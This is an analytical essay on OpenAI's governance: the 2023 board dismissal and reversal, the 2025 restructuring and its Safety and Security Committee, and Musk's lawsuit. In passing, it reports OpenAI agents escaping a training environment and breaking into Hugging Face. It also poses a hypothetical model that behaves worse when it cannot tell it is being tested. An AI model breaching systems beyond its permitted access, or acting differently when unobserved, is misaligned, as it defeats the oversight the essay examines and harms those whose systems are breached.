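McCauley had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist investors, but the board still relied on managers to keep it informed. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, she testified that the directors had come to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

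Toner had given her own account on a podcast two years earlier. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman failed to tell them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and several times gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that criticised OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. She said Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board.

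The ChatGPT example is the best known of these charges and probably the weakest. A forum post, *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, accepts that it is true but points out that the underlying model had been publicly available since March 2022 and that nobody expected the product's success. Not telling the board would count as misconduct only if the board had asked for notice of such launches, and no such request is public. The charge about safety processes is far more serious, because a board cannot do its job if it receives false information about them.

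Sutskever supplied much of the written evidence. At the request of the three outside directors, he compiled a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He sent it only to those directors, as a disappearing email. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

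Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and OpenAI's lawyer spent part of the deposition showing how little Sutskever had checked. One section of the memo concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model released that November, had to pass the company's Deployment Safety Board before release. Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about this, but he had never asked Kwon. He conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this."

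Murati has since shared some of that first-hand knowledge in recorded testimony, described in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her. This supports the directors' general complaint, but the memo relied so heavily on Murati that her testimony and Sutskever's are closer to one source than to two.

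The information also reached the directors by luck, because Sutskever, an executive with doubts about Altman, sat on the board and was prepared to act on them. An engineer with the same doubts would have had no comparable way to reach the board. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever and Murati had discussed Altman's removal "for a long time".

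### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

Altman denies that he is dishonest. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he told the jury in Musk's lawsuit, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Musk lost, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case concerned OpenAI's change of direction, not whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

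The nearest thing to a finding on that comes from WilmerHale, the law firm that carried out the promised review. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, which contains something for each side:

- The board's public statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The cause was a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman. Concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances had not led to the decision.
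- The directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".
- They had moved on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman answer their concerns.
- They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

Taylor also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). WilmerHale's first finding was that the statement reflected what the directors believed, not that Altman had deceived them.

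The second finding also does not rule out safety as a factor in the dismissal. Toner has said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. Directors who think their chief executive misinforms them about safety reviews have a reason to dismiss him even if they consider every current product safe.

A weakness in the review's design was that Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had both joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. A finding that he should have gone would have undone the agreement that gave them their seats. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, and having an interest in an outcome does not prove bias. But outsiders cannot check the review. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, WilmerHale never produced a written report. Altman told the magazine he believed every director who joined after his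 return had received an oral briefing. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes a person with direct knowledge who replied that this was "an absolute, outright lie".

On the day it released the summary, OpenAI put Altman back on the board, elected three more directors and announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for staff and contractors.

### Why legal power was not enough

The directors had the power to appoint any chief executive, but they could not find one the staff would work for. Murati, their first choice, signed the letter against them. After Altman returned, he thanked Shear, their second choice, for playing a "key and constructive role" in bringing him back.

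Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to resign believable. Normally an employee who resigns in protest gives up a salary, colleagues and unfinished work. Microsoft offered to hire everyone, including the leaders they wanted, and to provide the computing power they needed. If the staff had gone, the directors would still have had full legal control of the company, but only 23 employees would have remained.

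OpenAI also needed Microsoft for capital and computing power, which gave Microsoft influence over the board even though it had no vote. Altman had said earlier that year that OpenAI's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut off its servers. Much of Microsoft's investment is thought to have consisted of credits for its own cloud service, which the directors could not have spent anywhere else.

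Employees also had money at stake. Aprill and colleagues remark that the letter "may have meant more" if its signers had not been hoping to sell their shares. The sale went ahead in February 2024, after Altman's return, at a valuation of $80 billion, nearly three times that of a year before. It would be unfair to conclude that 747 people signed for money. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026 according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), testified that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend and had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. But most of the staff did not have to choose between saving the company and saving their shares, because both required signing the letter.

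The directors did little to persuade anyone. They had 52 pages of allegations but published one sentence of explanation. Meanwhile, McCauley said, the board heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." When executives warned that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported the staff's account of her remark at the time, and Sutskever confirmed it under oath.

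Toner's answer is defensible as a statement of charity law, because a charitable purpose may sometimes require closing the business. Sutskever himself could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right. But it was disastrous to tell the managers of 770 people this without explaining why it might apply to OpenAI then. The directors were also under pressure, and Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

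### The case against the directors

The directors, rather than the structure, may have been at fault. Sutskever, who voted with the majority, called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". His memo had suggested several people for the directors to interview, but he could not recall any discussion of interviewing them. He also misjudged the staff, whom he worked with every day, and had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

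The remedies would also have taken little effort. The directors could have hired outside lawyers to interview Murati and Kwon, told Microsoft beforehand, found a successor who had already agreed to serve, and given the staff two or three documented examples that Friday afternoon. Some of those 747 people would presumably have waited to hear more.

The board had a reason for some of its haste, though. Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but thought it impossible until several directors left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The dismissal needed four of six votes and had exactly four. Sutskever had also discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave over her paper, and at one point supported her leaving. Without her the vote would have been three to two, and one new director loyal to Altman would have made it a tie. A full inquiry would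 have taken weeks and involved executives who reported to Altman, any of whom might have told him.

None of this excuses the board's silence after the announcement, when it no longer had anything to keep secret from Altman. But better communication might have achieved less than the directors' critics suppose. Murati, who had supplied the screenshots, and Sutskever, who had written the memo, knew the case against Altman better than anyone, yet both signed the letter to bring him back. Once most of their colleagues were ready to leave, keeping Altman out would have meant losing most of the staff, even if the board had found a better chief executive.

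The directors' conduct probably explains why they lost so quickly and completely. A well-prepared board might have won, or at least kept its seats while Altman returned under tighter supervision. But it would still have faced the same supplier and share sale, and OpenAI's structure gave it no way to counter either. The structure may also have contributed to the directors' inexperience, since nobody outside the board could make them fill its empty seats or recruit people who had dismissed a chief executive before.

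### Whether such structures erode

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the profit motive of "superstakeholders", in this case OpenAI's staff and Microsoft, to how startups pay for what they need. A startup competing for scarce researchers cannot pay them enough in cash, so it pays partly in shares. OpenAI gave Microsoft a stake in its profits for much the same reason.

The founders were not a reliable counterweight, because their motives were mixed and they had added the for-profit parts themselves when donations ran short. Venture capital firms invested by buying employees' shares. OpenAI had protected its board against shareholder votes and lawsuits, and the chapter suggests that in doing so it may have been "solving for the wrong variable". The board's lack of ties to investors may even have made it slower to see how staff and Microsoft would react.

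The chapter discusses some remedies. A company could grant employees more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But someone has to measure safety, and a researcher whose shares vest in three years will hardly worry about a danger that might take ten years to appear. A company could also borrow at low interest, with debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. That would raise cash to pay staff, but according to the chapter, there are probably too few investors willing to lend on these terms.

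The best reply is that November 2023 did not test the theory. The staff overturned the removal of a person, and nobody had asked them to accept lower profits for safety. If the directors had ordered a two-month delay to GPT-4 Turbo and published their reasons, 747 people probably would not have resigned over it. The chapter describes its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation. It also cites research on companies owned by foundations, which are common in parts of Europe. These companies tend to be reasonably profitable, and scholars credit the arrangement with helping to preserve the foundation's mission. Nonprofit control can evidently last a long time in some industries.

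This reply limits the argument more than it refutes it. Few foundation-owned companies depend on a single supplier that is also their largest investor and is willing to hire their entire staff. But a board's other powers depend partly on its power to dismiss the chief executive. A chief executive usually obeys an order to delay a release because the directors could dismiss him for refusing. After November 2023, Altman had good reason to think the directors could not dismiss him, and any later director who wanted to give him such an order knew that.

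The employees' part in this seems at odds with the Right to Warn letter, which a group of mostly current and former OpenAI staff signed just over six months later. Only 23 OpenAI employees had declined to sign the letter against the board, so some people very likely signed both. They need not have changed their minds, since in November the staff had asked for new independent directors, not an end to oversight, and many seem to have sincerely thought the old board incompetent. But they had also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety, and had helped to remove directors who cared a great deal about it. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later testified that the replacements worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

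The staff also had power in November because the executives and the largest investor agreed with them, and because their position protected their own savings. The board gave way within five days of the dismissal. The people who signed the letter in June, by contrast, wanted to warn the public about risks their employers might prefer to keep quiet, and those who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

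## OpenAI's restructuring and the attorneys general's conditions

In December 2024, about a year after Altman's return, OpenAI's new board proposed to give up the power that the old board had used to dismiss him. The company announced that its business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own part of the PBC and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), signed by four critics of the plan, the nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's power over the company.

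### Opposition and reversal

OpenAI's argument for the change was mainly about money. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* quotes a letter in which the company told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of nonprofit control. OpenAI also risked having to pay back $26.6 billion if it did not adopt a structure its investors accepted. Luigi Zingales, one of the economists who described amoral drift, argued that a cap of 100 times the money invested hardly limits fundraising, so the real purpose of moving control must be to escape the mission. His argument is stronger on the caps than on control, because an investor who had watched the events of November 2023 had good reason to avoid a company whose board could dismiss its chief executive without warning.

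In April 2025, Not For Private Gain, a campaign that former OpenAI employee Page Hedley helped organise, published an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. The same month, twelve former employees made a similar case in a brief for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They included Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the Right to Warn letter. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California charities and other groups, also campaigned against the plan. The critics mainly objected that OpenAI had created its business in 2019 only to pay for its mission, and was now treating the business as the goal.

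On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all, although the company would still remove the profit caps. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, and her office had hired its own lawyers and an investment bank to examine the plan.

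Another motive for OpenAI may have been to fend off a takeover bid from Musk. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that the company was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit for this purpose. Founders often use such powers to protect themselves from shareholders. Nonprofit control can have the same effect if the nonprofit's directors are friendly to management.

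### The deal

OpenAI signed a memorandum with California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office on 27 October 2025. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of OpenAI Group, the new public benefit corporation. OpenAI valued the stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft, which could also have blocked the deal, received a stake of about 27%, worth $135 billion.

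The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. This concern is less serious because the Foundation's directors would not receive the money themselves, but they are responsible for its finances as well as its mission.

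Removing the profit caps costs the nonprofit the most if OpenAI succeeds enormously. Obsolete considers a scenario, based on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, in which OpenAI becomes worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have kept less than 1% of that and the nonprofit would have received most of it. Microsoft's 27% stake would be worth $8.3 trillion, before any dilution by new shares.

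The table shortens the comparison that Not For Private Gain drew up.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the business | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints directors, can remove them, approves safety decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | On safety and security issues |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Extended to the business through the nonprofit | The charity only | The Foundation's powers and the agreed conditions |
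| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About 9% to 19%, by press reports | 26%, plus the warrant |

In every row of the table, the outcome is at least as good for the nonprofit as the December 2024 plan, but in most rows it is worse than what the nonprofit had before. Each side could therefore call the result a win, depending on which comparison it used.

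### Who appoints and removes the directors

The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) has 28 clauses, and Delaware's conditions largely match them. It opens with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California, and its first clause commits OpenAI to keep its headquarters there. According to Obsolete, OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave the state if it did not get its way, though Altman later said he had promised Attorney General Bonta not to threaten to leave. As an elected official, Bonta had a reason to want OpenAI to stay, but this does not prove that he weakened the safety terms to protect jobs.

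Clause 2 gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It also gives the board power to remove them, but deliberately not sole power, because OpenAI Group's charter also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of OpenAI Group's directors in any twelve months. Obsolete wrongly reported that only the Foundation could appoint and remove directors.

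Shareholders can remove a director with a two-thirds vote, but investors would find this hard to do against the Foundation's wishes. On the October 2025 figures, shareholders other than the Foundation held 74% of the shares, so they would need about 90% of those shares to reach two-thirds, which they could not do without Microsoft. Only the Foundation could then fill the empty seat. Still, a director who often blocks profitable decisions now has to think about investors as well as the Foundation.

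The Foundation keeps these rights as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the company, create other shares that can vote for directors, or weaken Class N. However, clause 2 leaves the Foundation's board free to give up its Class N shares.

Clause 19 requires the Foundation to give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a serious reduction in its Class N rights, or a move out of California. His office can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. The clause does not give the attorney general a veto, so he would have to go to court to stop the change.

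### Safety decisions and the mission

Under Clause 8, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The clause specifically bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests. This is an exception to the balancing that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) normally do. The rule is part of OpenAI Group's charter and also applies to every decision the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) makes.

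A director can honestly believe that a fast release serves the mission, for example because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the market. So the rule excludes one kind of reason for a release but does not require caution.

The memorandum also commits OpenAI Group to follow the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if it comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But the promise is not in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, and in Not For Private Gain's view it would have to be there to be legally binding.

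### The Safety and Security Committee

Altman left the SSC in September 2024, four months after OpenAI formed it. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had recently joined the board, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the only director who had kept his seat through the events of November 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in a resolution dated 15 September 2024. The resolution was still not public when Not For Private Gain asked for it in November 2025.

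The restructuring kept the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as a committee of the Foundation. Its chair cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but can attend all of the board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Under clause 11, the SSC can require protective measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is supposed to give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

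It is hard to tell how the SSC uses this power. Soon after the restructuring, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain protections were in place. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, described the committee as having the final say on new models such as Astra, which OpenAI had released the week before. So the SSC presumably approved Astra's release, weeks after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The committee may have had good reasons or demanded changes first. Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's safety incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views.

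The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees, so what they know depends on their staff. The memorandum does not require the Foundation to staff the committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics published a year after the deal, claims it does. But clause 13 requires OpenAI Group to lend the Foundation employees and give it access to models and research free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so the committee could have a full-time staff if the board asked for one.

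According to the same review, OpenAI dissolved four of its safety teams in about two years, most recently its Preparedness team, shortly before the Hugging Face incident. A committee that relies on the company's evaluations has less information when the people who produced them have moved or left.

### A finished model, a deadline and an objection

Suppose OpenAI finishes a model on 1 March, has promised it to a large customer by 15 March, and will lose $300 million if the model is late. The model passes the company's risk thresholds. But the SSC sees in the test results that the model behaves worse when it cannot tell it is being tested, the same fault the hypothetical engineer found earlier. The SSC wants six more weeks of work.

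Formally, the SSC decides, and neither the chief executive nor OpenAI Group's board can overrule it. None of them is allowed to consider the $300 million. But the chief executive can still argue for 15 March on mission grounds. He might say that the customer will go to a competitor with weaker safeguards, or that lost revenue means less money for safety research. Either claim could be true, but if the committee accepted one, an outsider would find it almost impossible to tell whether it had done so because of the money.

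If the SSC refused to give way, management could next appeal to the Foundation's board, which created the committee and can presumably change it. The memorandum requires the Foundation to notify Bonta's office before materially changing the SSC's authority, but not before replacing the committee's members. Kolter would be harder to replace than the others because the chair cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, and only one other Foundation director currently meets that condition.

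OpenAI Group's directors would know about the dispute because Kolter attends their meetings, and some executives and staff would know too. But no clause requires anyone to tell the attorneys general or the public that the SSC has objected or withdrawn an objection. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company managers must be available every quarter. His lawyers could ask about the SSC at those meetings. OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but the report need not list the SSC's decisions.

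If the SSC won, outsiders would see a six-week delay, perhaps with no reason given, and if it backed down, a release on time. An employee would be the most likely person to tell the attorneys general about a suppressed objection, which makes the Right to Warn letter relevant again. Not For Private Gain expressed hope that the attorneys general would ask for written records, made at the time, of the SSC's decisions. This would take very little effort and would give the attorneys general much of the information they would otherwise lack.

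The example would be less clear if OpenAI wanted the model only for its own research. Clause 9 covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", which suggests that the SSC's approval right extends to work inside the company. But the most drastic measure in clause 11 is halting a release, and it is unclear from the memorandum whether the committee could stop a training run or forbid internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a training environment, so blocking a release would have come too late.

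### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the deal closed, the Foundation had nine directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Larry Summers resigned in November 2025. David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

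Delaware required that, by 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, not sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI met this condition on 9 September, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who is not a director of OpenAI Group, was joining its board. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, in addition to the SSC's chair. If "current" meant someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, one of those directors should have left OpenAI Group's board, and none did. It more likely means anyone serving at the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

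Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors now also sit on OpenAI Group's board, an overlap of 82%, down from 89%. To remove an OpenAI Group director, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need four of those nine to form a majority of six, and each of the four would be voting against a fellow member of OpenAI Group's board.

A company that wanted to avoid public criticism from its board would be unlikely to appoint Christiano. He helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback while at OpenAI, then left in 2021 and founded a research centre on AI alignment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also joined the SSC, which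 now has at least one member who has said publicly that developers should slow down when necessary.

He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet verify what the SSC does, so by that standard they cannot give it much credit.

Besides overlap, some directors' ties to OpenAI have raised doubts about their independence. The memorandum requires a majority of independent directors on OpenAI Group's board, but lets that board decide which directors are independent. Obsolete reviewed the eight directors of October 2025 and found that four might not qualify: Altman, as an employee, and D'Angelo, Taylor and Adebayo Ogunlesi, because they ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or stood to gain from its growth. If none of the four qualified, the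 board would lack an independent majority. With Vélez and Vince in place of Summers, the same count gives five independent directors out of nine, but only if neither banker's company has similar dealings with OpenAI.

According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo all held equity in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the restructuring. D'Angelo, who was a member of the SSC in 2024, could therefore gain personally when OpenAI grows, though a stake in a supplier isn't a reason to release an unsafe model.

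Clause 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers.

### The argument over control

Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan and singled out the SSC's approval right as the most important change. But it warned that if the directors who sit on both boards turn out to be loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire OpenAI Group's directors would be "effectively meaningless". In that case, the power would mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

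They also regret that the mission rule does not explicitly cover lobbying. A state might propose a law that would make OpenAI delay some releases. If OpenAI's directors treat their response as a safety issue, they may consider only the mission. If they treat it as government relations, they may weigh the cost to shareholders. The memorandum does not settle which is right. This could matter more than any single release, because a law, unlike a committee's decision, binds every developer. OpenAI has not always lobbied against regulation. After the Hugging Face incident, it wrote to California's governor in favour of stronger rules, including independent audits, though *OpenAI Report Card* observes that the company's own reforms are still voluntary.

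Jennings answered such doubts by pointing to her office's power. She represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity, and she told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". In her press release, she presented the deal as giving safety priority over profit across the whole enterprise. Speaking for OpenAI, Taylor made a partly financial case, saying that the nonprofit stays in control and "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." Todor Markov, a former employee who had opposed the plan, thought the outcome was better than he had expected. Because directors on both boards still owe a duty to the mission, the attorneys general can act if those directors neglect it.

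Bonta seems to intend to use his powers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, his office announced in September 2026 that it was investigating the Hugging Face incident. If the investigation leads to changes at OpenAI, critics will have less reason to call the structure a formality, though his office would still have acted after an incident rather than objecting beforehand.

The new structure may also have an advantage over the old one that neither side stresses. In November 2023 the directors' main power was to dismiss the chief executive, and they could not make the dismissal last. Staff would be unlikely to leave for Microsoft over a six-week delay to a model, so the SSC could plausibly use its power to delay models more than once. If management defied the committee, however, the nine directors who sit on both boards, including the chief executive, would have to enforce its decision inside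 OpenAI.

Obsolete had earlier suggested that OpenAI instead give the nonprofit $150 billion, separate it from the company and let it campaign for binding safety laws. The nonprofit would have lost its veto, but its directors would have had no divided loyalty. This would have resembled the December 2024 plan, with more money and a different purpose. Whether it would have been better depends mostly on whether one expects the SSC ever to use the veto.

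### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidential draft paperwork for a share listing with the US securities regulator in June 2026 (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year and told Fortune that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). According to Stan (2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*), Altman gave work on safety and alignment as the reason.

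Fundraising difficulties may also have contributed to the IPO delay. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the target for its current private fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Brockman said in November that he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

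A stock market listing would not by itself end any of the conditions. The Foundation would still hold its Class N shares, the mission rule would still be in the charter, and OpenAI Group would still need the Foundation's approval to create other shares that vote for directors. Because the Foundation alone appoints the board, OpenAI Group would probably count as a controlled company, which stock exchanges exempt from some of their rules on board independence. But the memorandum requires a majority of independent directors and entirely independent audit, pay and nominating committees.

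The pressure on the directors would change, though. Selling new shares would shrink the Foundation's 26% stake and make it somewhat easier for other shareholders to remove a director. If the stake fell to 20%, removal would require about 83% of the shares the Foundation doesn't hold, down from 90%. Employees and investors would also see how each delay affected the share price by the next morning. On the other hand, OpenAI would have to publish far more about itself, possibly including the contract that sets out the SSC's approval right.

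Public investors might eventually press the Foundation to give up Class N altogether. The Foundation's board would decide, and most of its members also owe duties to those investors.

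## Musk v. OpenAI: a private challenge to a change of structure

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court if the OpenAI Foundation's directors abandon its purpose. In August 2024, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its largest early donors, sued as a private person to enforce that purpose. A jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue.

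### The claims and the defences

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, in quarterly donations and office rent. He alleged that Altman and Brockman obtained this money by promising a charity that would put people ahead of profit, and then built a network of for-profit companies with Microsoft. By November 2024 his complaint had 26 claims, ranging from antitrust to racketeering, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). His AI company, xAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, had joined him as plaintiffs.

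The two claims that mattered most in the end were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A donor can create a charitable trust by giving money for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient then has a legal duty to use it for that purpose. A gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create one. Musk said his gifts came with the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source, meaning it would publish its technology. For unjust enrichment, Musk alleged that the defendants had kept a benefit at his expense that they had no right to keep.

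Neither of the terms on which Musk based his claim was about safety, although OpenAI's founders had agreed in 2015 that "safety should be a first-class requirement". The open-source term could even work against safety, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

OpenAI replied that Musk's money had come without conditions, that he had no right to sue, and that he had sued too late. It also pointed out that, in early talks about raising capital, he had proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company.

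Some evidence supported that account of his motives. In February 2025, while Musk was asking a judge to keep OpenAI's assets in the charity, he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for all of them. His lawyers also presented xAI to the court as a public benefit corporation about six months after it had dropped that status. A competitor can still have a valid claim, but OpenAI also pleaded "unclean hands", a defence that can defeat a plaintiff who has behaved unfairly in the same matter. OpenAI based this defence on Musk's efforts to hire away its staff for a rival business.

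### No injunction, March 2025

Musk first asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit until the trial. To get one, he had to show that he would probably win. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who heard the case, denied his request on 4 March 2025.

Musk's evidence of a trust was a set of emails. In June 2015, Altman described a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk answered, "Agree on all." In September 2017, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about it. No contract or gift document set out any conditions. Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's chance of proving a trust "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

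The judge was more sympathetic to Musk on what would follow if he proved that a charitable trust existed. Preventing a breach would then be in the public interest, she wrote, and using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit would cause irreparable harm. She offered to try this claim quickly, in the autumn of 2025. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, read her as thinking "that there might well be a charitable trust", according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025).

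*A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a forum post, argues that the open question was whether a trust existed. This reading is better than the view of some commentators that Musk's right to sue was the main obstacle, because Gonzalez Rogers accepted in a footnote that he could sue as a donor.

### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

She explained her reasons for that footnote in January 2026, in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026). Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons, the state's supreme court also allowed suits by people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as its trustees. The court wanted to supplement the attorney general's efforts without exposing charities to lawsuits from the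 general public.

In 2005 a California appeal court let a donor sue over a heart and chest surgery professorship at UCLA, which had taken the money but had not appointed a qualified professor. The current edition of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that judges often follow, lists the person who created a charitable trust among those who can enforce it. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk qualified.

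OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in much of the money because he had donated it through donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds get an immediate tax deduction, and the fund then legally owns the money. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, partly because so many people give this way that accepting the argument would have made a large share of charitable gifts much harder to enforce. She also applied California law because the assets and main activities of OpenAI's nonprofit are in California, although it is incorporated in Delaware.

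Musk and Zilis tried and failed to sue on the charity's behalf over self-dealing, meaning transactions in which a director has a financial interest. The California statute they relied on reserves such suits for the attorney general, the charity itself, its current members, directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general authorises. Musk had left the board in 2018 and Zilis in 2023. They had asked Attorney General Bonta to authorise them, but he had not replied by March 2025.

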